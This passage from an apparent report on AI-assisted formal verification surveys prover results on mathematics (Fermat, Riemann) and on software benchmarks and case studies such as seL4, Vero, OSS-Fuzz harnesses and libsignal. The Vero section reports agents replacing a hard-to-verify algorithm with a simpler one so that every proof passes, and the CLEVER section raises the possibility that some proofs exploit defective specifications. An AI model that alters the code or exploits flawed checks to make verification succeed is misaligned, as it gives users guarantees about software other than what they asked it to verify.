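Much of the progress came from general models rather than specialised provers. Moalla and colleagues' simple loop solved 598 PutnamBench problems in a single run each, at about $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, a more elaborate system using the same model, had solved 597 with four runs each and informal proofs to start from, at $1.47 per problem. AlphaProof had proved 50 of 100 research conjectures whose solutions mathematicians already knew. The simple loop matched that score with a cheap general model and a limit of about 30 cents per problem, and reached 78 with a stronger model. These results make it more likely that safety guarantees will become affordable in time, because proof search now gets cheaper whenever general models improve, even if nobody is working on provers. The tools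 around the model still matter. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in one loop and better in another that used its budget more efficiently.

The models' training data may have included published solutions to old Putnam problems. Such exposure is a weaker explanation for results on recent contests, and Moalla and colleagues report formal proofs of all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad. Their prover did much less well on unsolved research problems, settling eight of the 236 conjectures that they selected as open.

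### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof that drew on a great deal of earlier work. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort since 2024 to formalize a proof in Lean, and holds a five-year grant for it.

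Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents worked together on Prove2Me and produced about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text that language models generate. The announcement doesn't give a cost, but at an assumed $25 per million output tokens, the output alone would have cost about $150,000.

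According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean or mathematics that people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished that evening.

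The run depended on a lot of earlier human work, however. The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another project. Organisation also mattered. Anthropic's first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating well. The agents succeeded after the move to Prove2Me.

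Smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's budget. In an experiment at Anthropic, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Chen and colleagues report formalizing a textbook in 151,000 lines over 13 days, using two subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. Another group had earlier used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Comparing the two projects exaggerates the saving, because subscriptions charge a flat rate whatever the computing costs, the books differ, and the later project had better models. Still, in *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) tells mathematicians that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can now verify their own papers, which until recently took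 a specialist.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude had a human proof of Fermat's theorem to translate, but the Riemann hypothesis had no proof until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found one with Claude. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) estimates that the proof's 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

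Human guidance mattered much more here. In Alpöge's account, reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the search to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there. His timeline of the advances runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have done this alone, and that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician.

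Marcus's point is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Claude solved the problem from a single prompt. It is a weaker objection to the bet on verification, because programmers can tell an AI why they think their code works, much as Alpöge gave Claude his idea. But the cost of this proof should include Alpöge's time, and few people could have given the same guidance.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the short edition, which is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and found that it proves exactly the same five theorems. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had by then guessed that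 most of the original would turn out to be unnecessary. Line counts are therefore a very poor measure of what a prover has achieved. The original's 17 million lines, compared with 200,000 for the seL4 proof, do not show that AI can now verify something 85 times as hard.

Landymore also describes mathematicians' frustration with a proof they can't read. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with help from several AI models. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it took from the Lean version without proving them. Being hard to read is a serious drawback in mathematics, since people want proofs partly to learn from them. But buyers of verified software mostly want to know that the proof is valid, which a checker can confirm.

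Checking took little time even at this scale. All six checkers that Rubinstein ran on the short edition finished within five hours. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, itself formally verified, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Compiling a huge proof from its source takes more computing power. Buzzard writes on Xena, his project's blog, that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, and that he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

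Some new AI mathematics comes without a formal proof. Of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, around 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena, and some of that code does not prove the main theorem. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations. If so, formalizing a proof still takes noticeable extra work, even for a company whose model can find the proof.

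### Short statements and mature libraries

In *AIProver* (2026), a judge rather than Lean decides whether a formal theorem means the same as the informal original. This was easy for Fermat's theorem, because the statement takes one line and a program confirmed that it matched Mathlib's version. The Riemann hypothesis also had a formal statement before it had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the statement sixteen months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

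Nobody had to review the other 29,500 theorems in the Fermat proof for their meaning, because a badly chosen one could only fail to help. This is encouraging for software, because the invariants that took up so much of the seL4 proof are also intermediate statements that nobody outside the proof needs to trust. An AI that can invent and prove thousands of such statements might take over a large part of that work. However, the Fermat agents had a published argument to guide them, while the seL4 team had to discover its invariants. The Riemann proof is better evidence on whether AI can discover such statements, because no published argument existed.

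The seL4 team revised its specifications hundreds of times during the proof, whereas the goal stayed fixed in all of the mathematical tests. Even in mathematics, a formal statement becomes long when the library lacks the definitions it needs. According to Xena, formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Another company, Axiom, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions that matter to its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

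Missing definitions also seem to make proof search harder. Lean's library, Mathlib, has nearly two million lines, and Lean's own guide calls it impractical to build formal proofs from scratch. Ganguly and colleagues tested EUREKA on 450 graduate-level statements about random processes. It proved 111 of the 114 statements for which the existing definitions sufficed, or 97 per cent. The other 336 involved objects that Mathlib does not define, so the statements had to list the properties of those objects as assumptions. EUREKA proved 243 of these, or 72 per cent, though they may also have been harder for other reasons. A company that wants to verify its own payment system may face the same difficulty, because payment systems have no library comparable to Mathlib.

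AI can write libraries too, as the Fermat run shows, but a library that others can build on has to meet a higher standard than a single proof. Most of the Fermat code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at formal proof. They welcome a large formalization effort in principle, but worry that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. The short Riemann proof suggests that AI can also clean up its own proofs. But a theorem doesn't change once it is proved, so we can learn little from these results about the cost of keeping a proof up to date while a program changes.

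Mathematical benchmarks are also easier than software verification because nearly all their statements are true. Ganguly and colleagues even told their agents that each statement was provable and that they should keep going. A program may well contain a bug, in which case no proof of its correctness exists. Provers can look for a refutation instead, and the Meta team's prover exposed several wrongly formalized conjectures this way. But a search can also find neither a proof nor a refutation. After EUREKA failed on those 96 statements about random processes, its developers spent an hour on each looking for a refutation and found only two. The other 94 may be true but hard to prove. A company whose prover failed this way on its software would not know whether to pay for a longer search or start looking for a bug.

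## Tests on program verification: does skill at mathematics carry over?

An AI prover that solves almost every Putnam problem could still be bad at verifying software. The bet on automated proving depends on whether the skill carries over, because the best-known results are in mathematics, while most of the demand is for guarantees about programs. Researchers have tested AI on short programs, which resemble a software component, and on proofs from large code repositories, which are closer to a whole computer system. None of these tests covers an AI system's effects on the world.

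### What a program adds to a theorem

One example program adds up a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ by starting a total at 0 and adding each number to it, from first to last. The specification requires the final total to equal S(x₁, …, xₙ), where S is defined recursively in the usual way: the sum of an empty list is 0, and the sum of any other list is its first number plus the sum of the rest.

A loop can run any number of times, so a verifier can't check each pass separately. As with the square-root program earlier, it needs an invariant that every pass preserves, called a loop invariant. A suitable one here is:

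*After k passes, the total equals S(x₁, …, xₖ).*

Before the first pass, k = 0 and both sides are 0. After the last pass, k = n and the invariant is the specification. The next pass adds xₖ₊₁ to the total, so it preserves the invariant if

*S(x₁, …, xₖ₊₁) = S(x₁, …, xₖ) + xₖ₊₁.*

*Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) uses this loop as an example and reports that Dafny cannot connect the program to the specification without help, though most people would find the connection too obvious to prove. The definition of S takes numbers off the front of the list, while the program adds them at the back. For the list 3, 5, 2, the specification computes 3 + (5 + (2 + 0)) and the program computes ((0 + 3) + 5) + 2. The missing proof is by induction on the length of the list. For one number, x₁ + 0 = 0 + x₁. For a longer list, the definition gives x₁ + S(x₂, …, xₖ₊₁). The list x₂,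 …, xₖ₊₁ is shorter by one, so its sum is S(x₂, …, xₖ) + xₖ₊₁, and adding x₁ gives S(x₁, …, xₖ) + xₖ₊₁.

In the full example, this loop runs inside another one to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the list. The inner loop needs three more invariants. The largest sum recorded so far must be the sum of some stretch, no stretch with an earlier starting point may have a larger sum, and no stretch already examined from the current starting point may have one either. None of this is deep mathematics, but the whole proof fails if one invariant is missing, and it is often hard to tell from the error message which one.

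Programs also change memory. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that theorems about software often have the form {P} C {Q}, called a Hoare triple, which means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. In the paper's example from seL4, C swaps the contents of two memory slots, and the theorem is that if no reference pointed to a missing object before the swap, none does after it.

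Concurrent programs are even harder to verify, because several threads change the same memory at once. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and an invariant has to hold in all of them. The tests barely cover such programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) names concurrent protocols as the main kind of software missing from its benchmark, and it also leaves proof maintenance to future work.

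Putnam problems use definitions that all Lean users share, whereas a software project adds its own. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted everything a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The average Putnam theorem depended on about three items from Lean's libraries and nothing else. The average theorem from the software repositories depended on 11 library items and 38 from the project itself.

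### Short programs

In 2025, models could write short programs but could rarely prove them correct. On *VERINA*, a benchmark from that year with 189 programming tasks in Lean, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of tasks and adequate specifications for 52.3 per cent, but its success rate on proofs was 4.9 per cent. In *VeriBench*, also from 2025, a model had to turn each of 113 Python functions into a Lean file with code, tests, theorems and proofs. Only 12.5 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs compiled, although a self-optimizing agent reached nearly 90 per cent.

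*CLEVER* (2025) is stricter. A model writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written one. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the human-written specification. The best systems of the time completed all these steps for one of the 161 problems.

Results depended heavily on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., September 2025) tested whether off-the-shelf models could write verified code from 12,504 formal specifications. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny does much of the proof search itself, which leaves less for the model to write, but the sets of problems also differed. When models had to write only the proofs, the best score in Dafny had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

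Later models have done far better on all three Lean benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the CoCo-Prover system on VERINA's proofs. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on an enlarged version of the VeriBench benchmark, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) ran three agents on CLEVER.

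| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA: proofs | 4.9% (o3) | 100% (CoCo-Prover with GPT-5.6-Terra, October) |
| VeriBench: files that compile | 12.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100% (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, enlarged version) |
| CLEVER: the whole task | 0.6% (best of several systems) | 36.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The CLEVER score of 36.6 per cent, or 59 problems, is misleadingly low. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 human specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. In 15 problems the specification had the form "P and Q" when it should have been "if P, then Q". Suppose a program should return the largest number in any non-empty list. The specification "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number" is false for an empty list whatever the program does, so no program can meet it. Another 13 descriptions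 had more than one reasonable reading, and a model that chose a different reading from the benchmark's scored nothing.

By the researchers' own standard, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems, or 98.8 per cent. It completed the whole task, with a valid specification of its own and a proof that its program met it, for 151 problems, or 96.2 per cent of the 157 that had no defect making them impossible. The agents themselves judged whether a specification was valid, though the researchers inspected Claude's verdicts, so this figure is less certain than a count of checked proofs. Still, people had written faulty specifications for about half of a set of very short functions, and AI found the faults. That is encouraging for the bet's second claim, that AI makes specifications cheap.

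Miranda and colleagues report much less encouraging results on the same point. Their agents started from Python code and had to decide which theorems to state. All the files that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 produced compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10 per cent of what the human-written theorems covered. A language model estimated that coverage, and its scores agreed only moderately with human raters' scores (a correlation of 0.70 after calibration). Coverage can also be low because an agent stated different theorems rather than bad ones. Still, the result is consistent with the CLEVER result if models are good at formalizing a requirement that somebody has described but poor at deciding what to require.

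Yao and colleagues also report that CoCo-Prover proved all 161 CLEVER problems when given the specifications and programs. The earlier audit had found four of the problems impossible as written, two of them because they depended on unsolved conjectures. Either CoCo-Prover worked on corrected versions or some of its proofs exploit the defects.

Some of the progress came from dividing proofs into parts. Prometheus, a system from Wang and colleagues dated October 2025, moves each loop into a separate procedure with its own specification, verifies the procedures one at a time, and then merges code and proofs back into the original program. If a step fails, it proposes a smaller lemma and tries to prove that first. Claude Sonnet 3.7 verified 19 of 22 Dafny programs this way, compared with 15 when it only received Dafny's error messages and tried again. The whole gain came from the ten programs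 with nested loops, where successes rose from six to ten. With so few programs, these success rates are rough, but dividing proofs still helped a year later. When Yao and colleagues removed the part of CoCo-Prover that proposes shared lemmas, it solved 27 of 30 test problems instead of all 30 and cost 42 per cent more.

### A textbook translated from Rocq to Lean

The parts of real software depend on one another. In February 2026, Theorem Labs' experiment *lf-lean* tested how AI handles such dependencies. The company had AI models translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and formal reasoning about programs, from Rocq into Lean, and prove each translation correct. The models did not translate the textbook's proofs. More than 90 per cent of the statements depend on earlier ones, and some on as many as 61.

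The original served as the specification for each translation, so nobody had to write one. For each Rocq statement, a program derived the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. A model wrote the Lean version, an existing tool imported it into Rocq, and the model then proved in Rocq that the two versions matched. A grading program checked that the proof was valid, proved the right theorem and relied on no extra assumptions.

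The theorem requires the two versions to match part by part. A test of logical equivalence alone would accept "1 = 1" as a translation of "my compiler is correct", because any two true statements are logically equivalent.

The models translated and verified 1,237 statements, or 97 per cent, without human help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and blocked the remaining 33. People solved those six by hand in about 15 hours, or two person-days, and the models then finished the rest.

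When a model had to translate a statement and all its dependencies in one go, each further dependency cut the number of successes to about a third. At that rate, nine dependencies make success about 20,000 times rarer, and the company saw no successes beyond nine. The models succeeded when they instead received verified translations of the dependencies and had to add only one new piece. Of the statements that added two to four lines, 93 per cent were easy, meaning that they took little computing, but none that added 20 lines or more were easy.

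Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people about 2.75 years of work, and that the models did the proofs more than 350 times faster. That ratio compares 2.5 person-years with 15 hours, and both numbers are rough. The 2.5 person-years are based on the historical pace of projects such as seL4 and CompCert, but a textbook may be easier. The 15 hours exclude the work of building the translation system. The ratio also excludes the price of computing, though the models wrote about 7 million lines of Rocq proofs. Even if the estimated speed-up is ten times too high, the saving in labor is very large.

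The method suits jobs where an existing program defines the correct behavior, such as translating code, speeding it up or reorganizing it. A company could use it to move old software into a safer language. New software has no original to match, so somebody still has to write its specification.

### Proofs from large codebases

Two tests in 2026 have used the seL4 kernel. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 200,000 explained steps from seL4's proofs. Given the relevant definitions and lemmas, the model proved 51.67 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems that were not in its training data. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent, by GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems.

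He and colleagues combined a small model with a search. The model proposes up to 128 next steps, Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard results that duplicate earlier ones or have counterexamples. The search then continues from the most promising of the rest. The system proved 77.6 per cent of the theorems in three test sets, compared with 40.3 per cent for Sledgehammer, a conventional search tool that comes with Isabelle. It still proved 69.8 per cent of the theorems from parts of seL4 that were absent from the training data.

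The AI mostly proved the easy theorems, so this result doesn't mean that AI could now do three-quarters of the work on seL4. It proved about 20 per cent of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, and the human proofs of all the theorems it proved make up only 36.2 per cent of the proof lines in the test. The test also supplied every statement, including the invariants that the seL4 team had to discover for itself.

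Xin and colleagues tested models on 500 theorems from 23 Lean repositories for compilers, protocols and similar software. In February 2026 the best general model they tried, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41.0 per cent when given exactly the definitions and lemmas used in the known proof, and 34.8 per cent when given as much of the repository as would fit. Finding the relevant material was therefore only a small part of the difficulty, and the size of the repository mattered more. With the relevant material selected, Gemini proved 47.6 per cent of the theorems from the 21 smaller repositories and 17.6 per cent of those from the two largest. Failure was also more likely when a theorem depended on a long chain of definitions.

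Vero, from August 2026, is the closest of these tests to verifying a whole system. It has 43 repositories, converted to Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. A simple one, from a bank ledger, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. In the main test, an agent has 90 minutes to write all the code in a repository and prove every specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight.

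If each specification had an independent 87.3 per cent chance of success, a repository with the average number of specifications, 63, would have about one chance in 5,000 of being complete (0.873⁶³). GPT-5.5 completed a far larger share of repositories than that, so its failures must cluster. Ye and colleagues explain that the unproved specifications in a repository typically share a few missing invariants, without which they all fail. In repositories that agents finished, helper lemmas made up a median of more than 70 per cent of the proof text, and most of these lemmas served several specifications.

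Agents sometimes made a proof easier by changing the program. In five runs they replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one, and proved all 250 specifications. Agents that had to keep the original algorithms proved 201. A buyer who cares more about safety than speed may welcome the change, but the higher cost of running the program offsets part of the savings on verification.

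Scores on Vero depend heavily on how much reasoning a model does and how its work is organized. GPT-5.5 finished 27 repositories at its highest reasoning-effort setting and two at its default. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues ran cheaper models on the version of Vero that supplies the code. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed three repositories in Google's standard coding agent and 26 in CoCo-Prover, which tracks dependencies between lemmas and allocates effort. It still left 17 repositories unfinished with CoCo-Prover.

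### One skill or two?

One reading of these results is that proving is a single general skill, so whatever makes AI better at mathematics will also make it better at verifying software. The most direct evidence comes from Humanize, an AI prover that solves every problem in PutnamBench. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it proved 97.5 per cent of CLEVER, 98.9 per cent of VERINA and 85.7 per cent of AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms, according to Yao and colleagues. Prices are similar too. CoCo-Prover, using the cheap model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, spent between 25 and 67 cents per solved problem on these three benchmarks. EUREKA, using a slightly newer version of that model, averaged 17 cents on Putnam problems, including failed attempts.

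The other reading is that mathematics and software need separate skills, and that a prover fails on software because it lacks the context, libraries and habits of the field. The best evidence for this is Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model specialized in Lean proofs. It solved only 5.6 per cent of Xin and colleagues' software theorems, even when the relevant material was selected for it, while general models solved up to 41.0 per cent. A smaller example comes from He and colleagues, who asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to prove the seL4 theorem about swapping memory slots, which human experts proved in three steps. Both models recognized the project but misused a proof command its developers had written for it and cited lemmas that don't exist.

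Neither result is strong evidence that the skills are separate. Goedel-Prover-V2 is much smaller than the general models, and Xin and colleagues say their test cannot isolate why it did so badly. Aristotle, another prover known for its results in mathematics, scored 69 per cent on an easier subset of 100 theorems, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 65 per cent. The seL4 example is a single theorem, and the two models worked without the tools that agents now use to look up lemmas and test each step.

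Scores do drop on large repositories, but the problem doesn't seem to be unique to software. Anthropic's agents also lost track of the Fermat proof at first, and EUREKA did worse where Mathlib lacked the definitions. In both fields, AI does well on short statements in familiar terms and struggles with long projects that have their own definitions, which are more common in software. So the skill does carry over, and proof search is already cheap for small components with a clear specification. For whole systems, the limit is organization, which has improved quickly in 2026.

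If that is right, the structure of a codebase will affect the cost of verifying it as much as the choice of AI prover. The models in lf-lean could work on one small piece at a time because a finished textbook has parts that never change. Real software rarely has such stable parts, as the seL4 team found.

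## Case reports: what AI-assisted verification of real software has cost

A team that verifies real software has to choose the program, write the specification and build a model of the programming language, all of which a benchmark provides. The team's report is therefore better evidence than a benchmark result about the full cost of a guarantee. But these reports are a selective sample, because teams choose their targets and tend to publish when they succeed. Most of the cases here concern a software component, and none concerns the effects of an AI system on the world. The broadest case covers nearly everything that an attacker can reach by radio in a small aircraft, which is close to a whole system.

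### A quadcopter that attackers could not take over

A good test of verified software under attack took place before AI could write proofs. In the 2010s the US defence research agency DARPA paid researchers to rebuild the software of quadcopters, helicopters and cars using formal methods, in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the programme began by giving professional security testers six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The testers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. While the quadcopter was in flight, they made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

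The researchers then gave the quadcopter a slightly more powerful processor and its first real-time operating system (one that responds within fixed time limits). They rewrote much of its software, including the flight control, in a new language designed to produce memory-safe C, meaning C that never reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it. The new system had about 80,000 lines of code. The researchers proved that it was memory-safe, that it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that any proper message reaching the aircraft would eventually affect the motors. The last proof does not rule out jamming, since a jammed message never arrives.

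After 16 months the testers got another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in by radio. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware.

The comparison is unusually fair, because the testers had the same time and access before and after. But the original quadcopter had no security at all, and a simple credential check might have stopped the first attack without any proof. The rebuilt aircraft was clearly much harder to hijack, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

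HACMS also shows how much work redesign can take. At least four organisations contributed languages, an operating system or analysis tools, and the rebuilt quadcopter still had only about 80 per cent of the original's navigation between GPS waypoints. Fisher and colleagues list developing code and proofs together, rather than verifying existing code, among the reasons verification had become practical. Anyone with millions of lines of existing code would have to rewrite them to benefit from this approach.

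### Turning a fuzzing test into a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind the textbook translation, started instead from existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project included libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

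Writing specifications for so many libraries would normally be a huge job, but the project avoided most of it by using existing tests. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. To fuzz a library, someone first has to write a harness, a short program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. The fuzzer runs the harness and checks for crashes, so every harness comes with the requirement that no input should crash it.

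According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved a theorem for each of 239 harnesses, roughly as follows:

*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

An assertion is a check that programmers write into their code to stop the program if a condition is false. An input just under the limit has about 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

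A made-up example shows how an attempted proof can expose a bug. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number n from its input, reserves n + 1 bytes of memory and writes a byte there. The prover has to show that n + 1 is always greater than 0. As with the absolute-value program, 32-bit arithmetic breaks this for a single value. If n = 4,294,967,295, then n + 1 wraps round to 0, and the program writes to memory it never reserved. The proof gets stuck here until somebody adds a line that rejects this value. A test with a random n has one chance in about 4.3 billion of hitting it. Good fuzzers try extreme values on purpose, but they can't try every combination of conditions in a large program.

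The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes for them. Some were logic errors. Others, including one in libexpat, could make a program write past the end of a buffer. Donaldson had left verification for fuzzing, but here verification found bugs that fuzzing had missed. However, Anthropic writes that AI can now find software bugs easily. An AI model that only read the code might have found many of the same bugs for less money, so they are weaker evidence for the value of proofs than their number suggests.

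The theorems concern compiled code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. In a model of such a processor, a state consists of the contents of the memory and registers and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction turns one state into another. The proof has to show that the program, given any permitted input, never reaches a forbidden state and eventually exits. Because the theorem is about the instructions that the processor executes, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, as seL4's original proof did. It does depend on the accuracy of the processor model and of a description of how Linux behaves.

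Each program in the project runs as a single thread, has a fixed memory budget and contains all the library code it needs in one file. OpenNET lists multithreading, libraries loaded at run time and misbehaving hardware as risks the proofs don't cover. Most people run these libraries on other kinds of processor and load them at run time, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026).

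A harness may also call only a few of a library's functions, and the theorem does not cover the others. Even for the functions it covers, the theorem does not require correct results, so a parser that read every number in a file as zero would satisfy it.

Two smaller experiments dealt with richer requirements. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal version of Python's rules. The proof covers every program in that part of Python, but Python has no precise official definition, so confidence that the formal rules were right came from testing. The team generated more than 1.7 million random programs and ran each one in both the new interpreter and CPython, the usual one. The results agreed for 99.95 per cent of the programs,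 and the remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases.

### 180 million lines of proof

Reports differ on how much proof Claude wrote. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (OpenNET and Smith, 2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines but links to the same announcement.

The lower figure fits the other numbers much better. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions. If all 239 proofs were that long, they would total 143 million lines, and a few very long proofs could easily raise the total to 180 million. A total of a billion would require an average of 4.2 million lines per proof, seven times the reported size. Keles may have been counting abandoned drafts or exaggerating.

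Claude wrote 600,000 lines of proof for 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof had 23 lines for each line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions. Claude's proofs are therefore much longer than seL4's for a comparable amount of source code. They also establish much less, since most show only that a program won't crash, while the seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification. Some of the length comes from working with machine code, and some is probably unnecessary, like most of the first Riemann proof.

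Long proofs take longer to check, but the extra time is modest. One checker checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in about 28 minutes. At the same speed, 180 million lines would take about five hours. This is only a rough estimate because Rocq and Lean differ. Separate computers can also check separate programs at the same time.

The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. If all 15 people named on the announcement had worked on it full-time for four weeks, the total would be 300 person-days, or about a day and a quarter per harness. This estimate probably leaves out earlier work on the tools and the processor model, and it would be too high if some of the 15 also had other work.

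For the Fermat proof, Claude produced about 460 output tokens per line of finished proof. At that rate, and at the $25 per million output tokens assumed earlier, the computing for 180 million lines would cost about $2 million, or roughly $9,000 per harness. This is a guess, and the true cost could be ten times higher or lower. Proofs about machine code may be repetitive and need fewer tokens per line, but failed attempts and input tokens add to the cost.

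At $50 an hour, $9,000 would pay a specialist for about four and a half weeks. CompCert's developers spent about six person-years writing 100,000 lines of Rocq. A person would have written a far shorter proof than Claude did, but four and a half weeks is very little time to prove anything about 18,000 machine instructions.

### An x86 program and a messaging protocol

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began building an x86 model in Lean in mid-September 2026, with experts guiding leading AI models. They published their first proof on 30 October.

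The proof covers a complete run of one program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which does a lot of work before a program's own code begins. Leip estimates that a plain C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before that point on x86 with glibc as on RISC-V with musl, the smaller library that Anthropic and Theorem used. The musl routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four jumps on RISC-V. The glibc routine that Zellic had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its developers optimised it for speed on particular processors.

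The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, though the theorem limits what it may do before then, including what text it may output. The theorem assumes the specific processor in Zellic's development machine. On a different processor, glibc may choose different routines, and the proof would no longer apply.

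This is a narrow result for six weeks of work, but Zellic now has a processor model, a vocabulary for stating theorems and proof tools that it can use on other programs. Leip treats the processor model and the checker as work that only has to be done once. Reusable components of this kind took the seL4 team nine person-years, although the team also had to develop some of the underlying methods.

The most demanding property in any of these reports concerns Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified part of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, at the level of machine code. One agent wrote specifications with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved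 specification.

Unlike a no-crash theorem, which concerns one program, a secrecy proof has to cover what an attacker can learn while two phones exchange messages. The proofs show that the phones can authenticate each other and that the key they agree on at the start stays secret. They also show forward secrecy, meaning that somebody who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become private again after a theft. Cryptographers often prove such properties for a protocol on paper, but Chaudhuri and colleagues describe theirs as the first proofs to connect these properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

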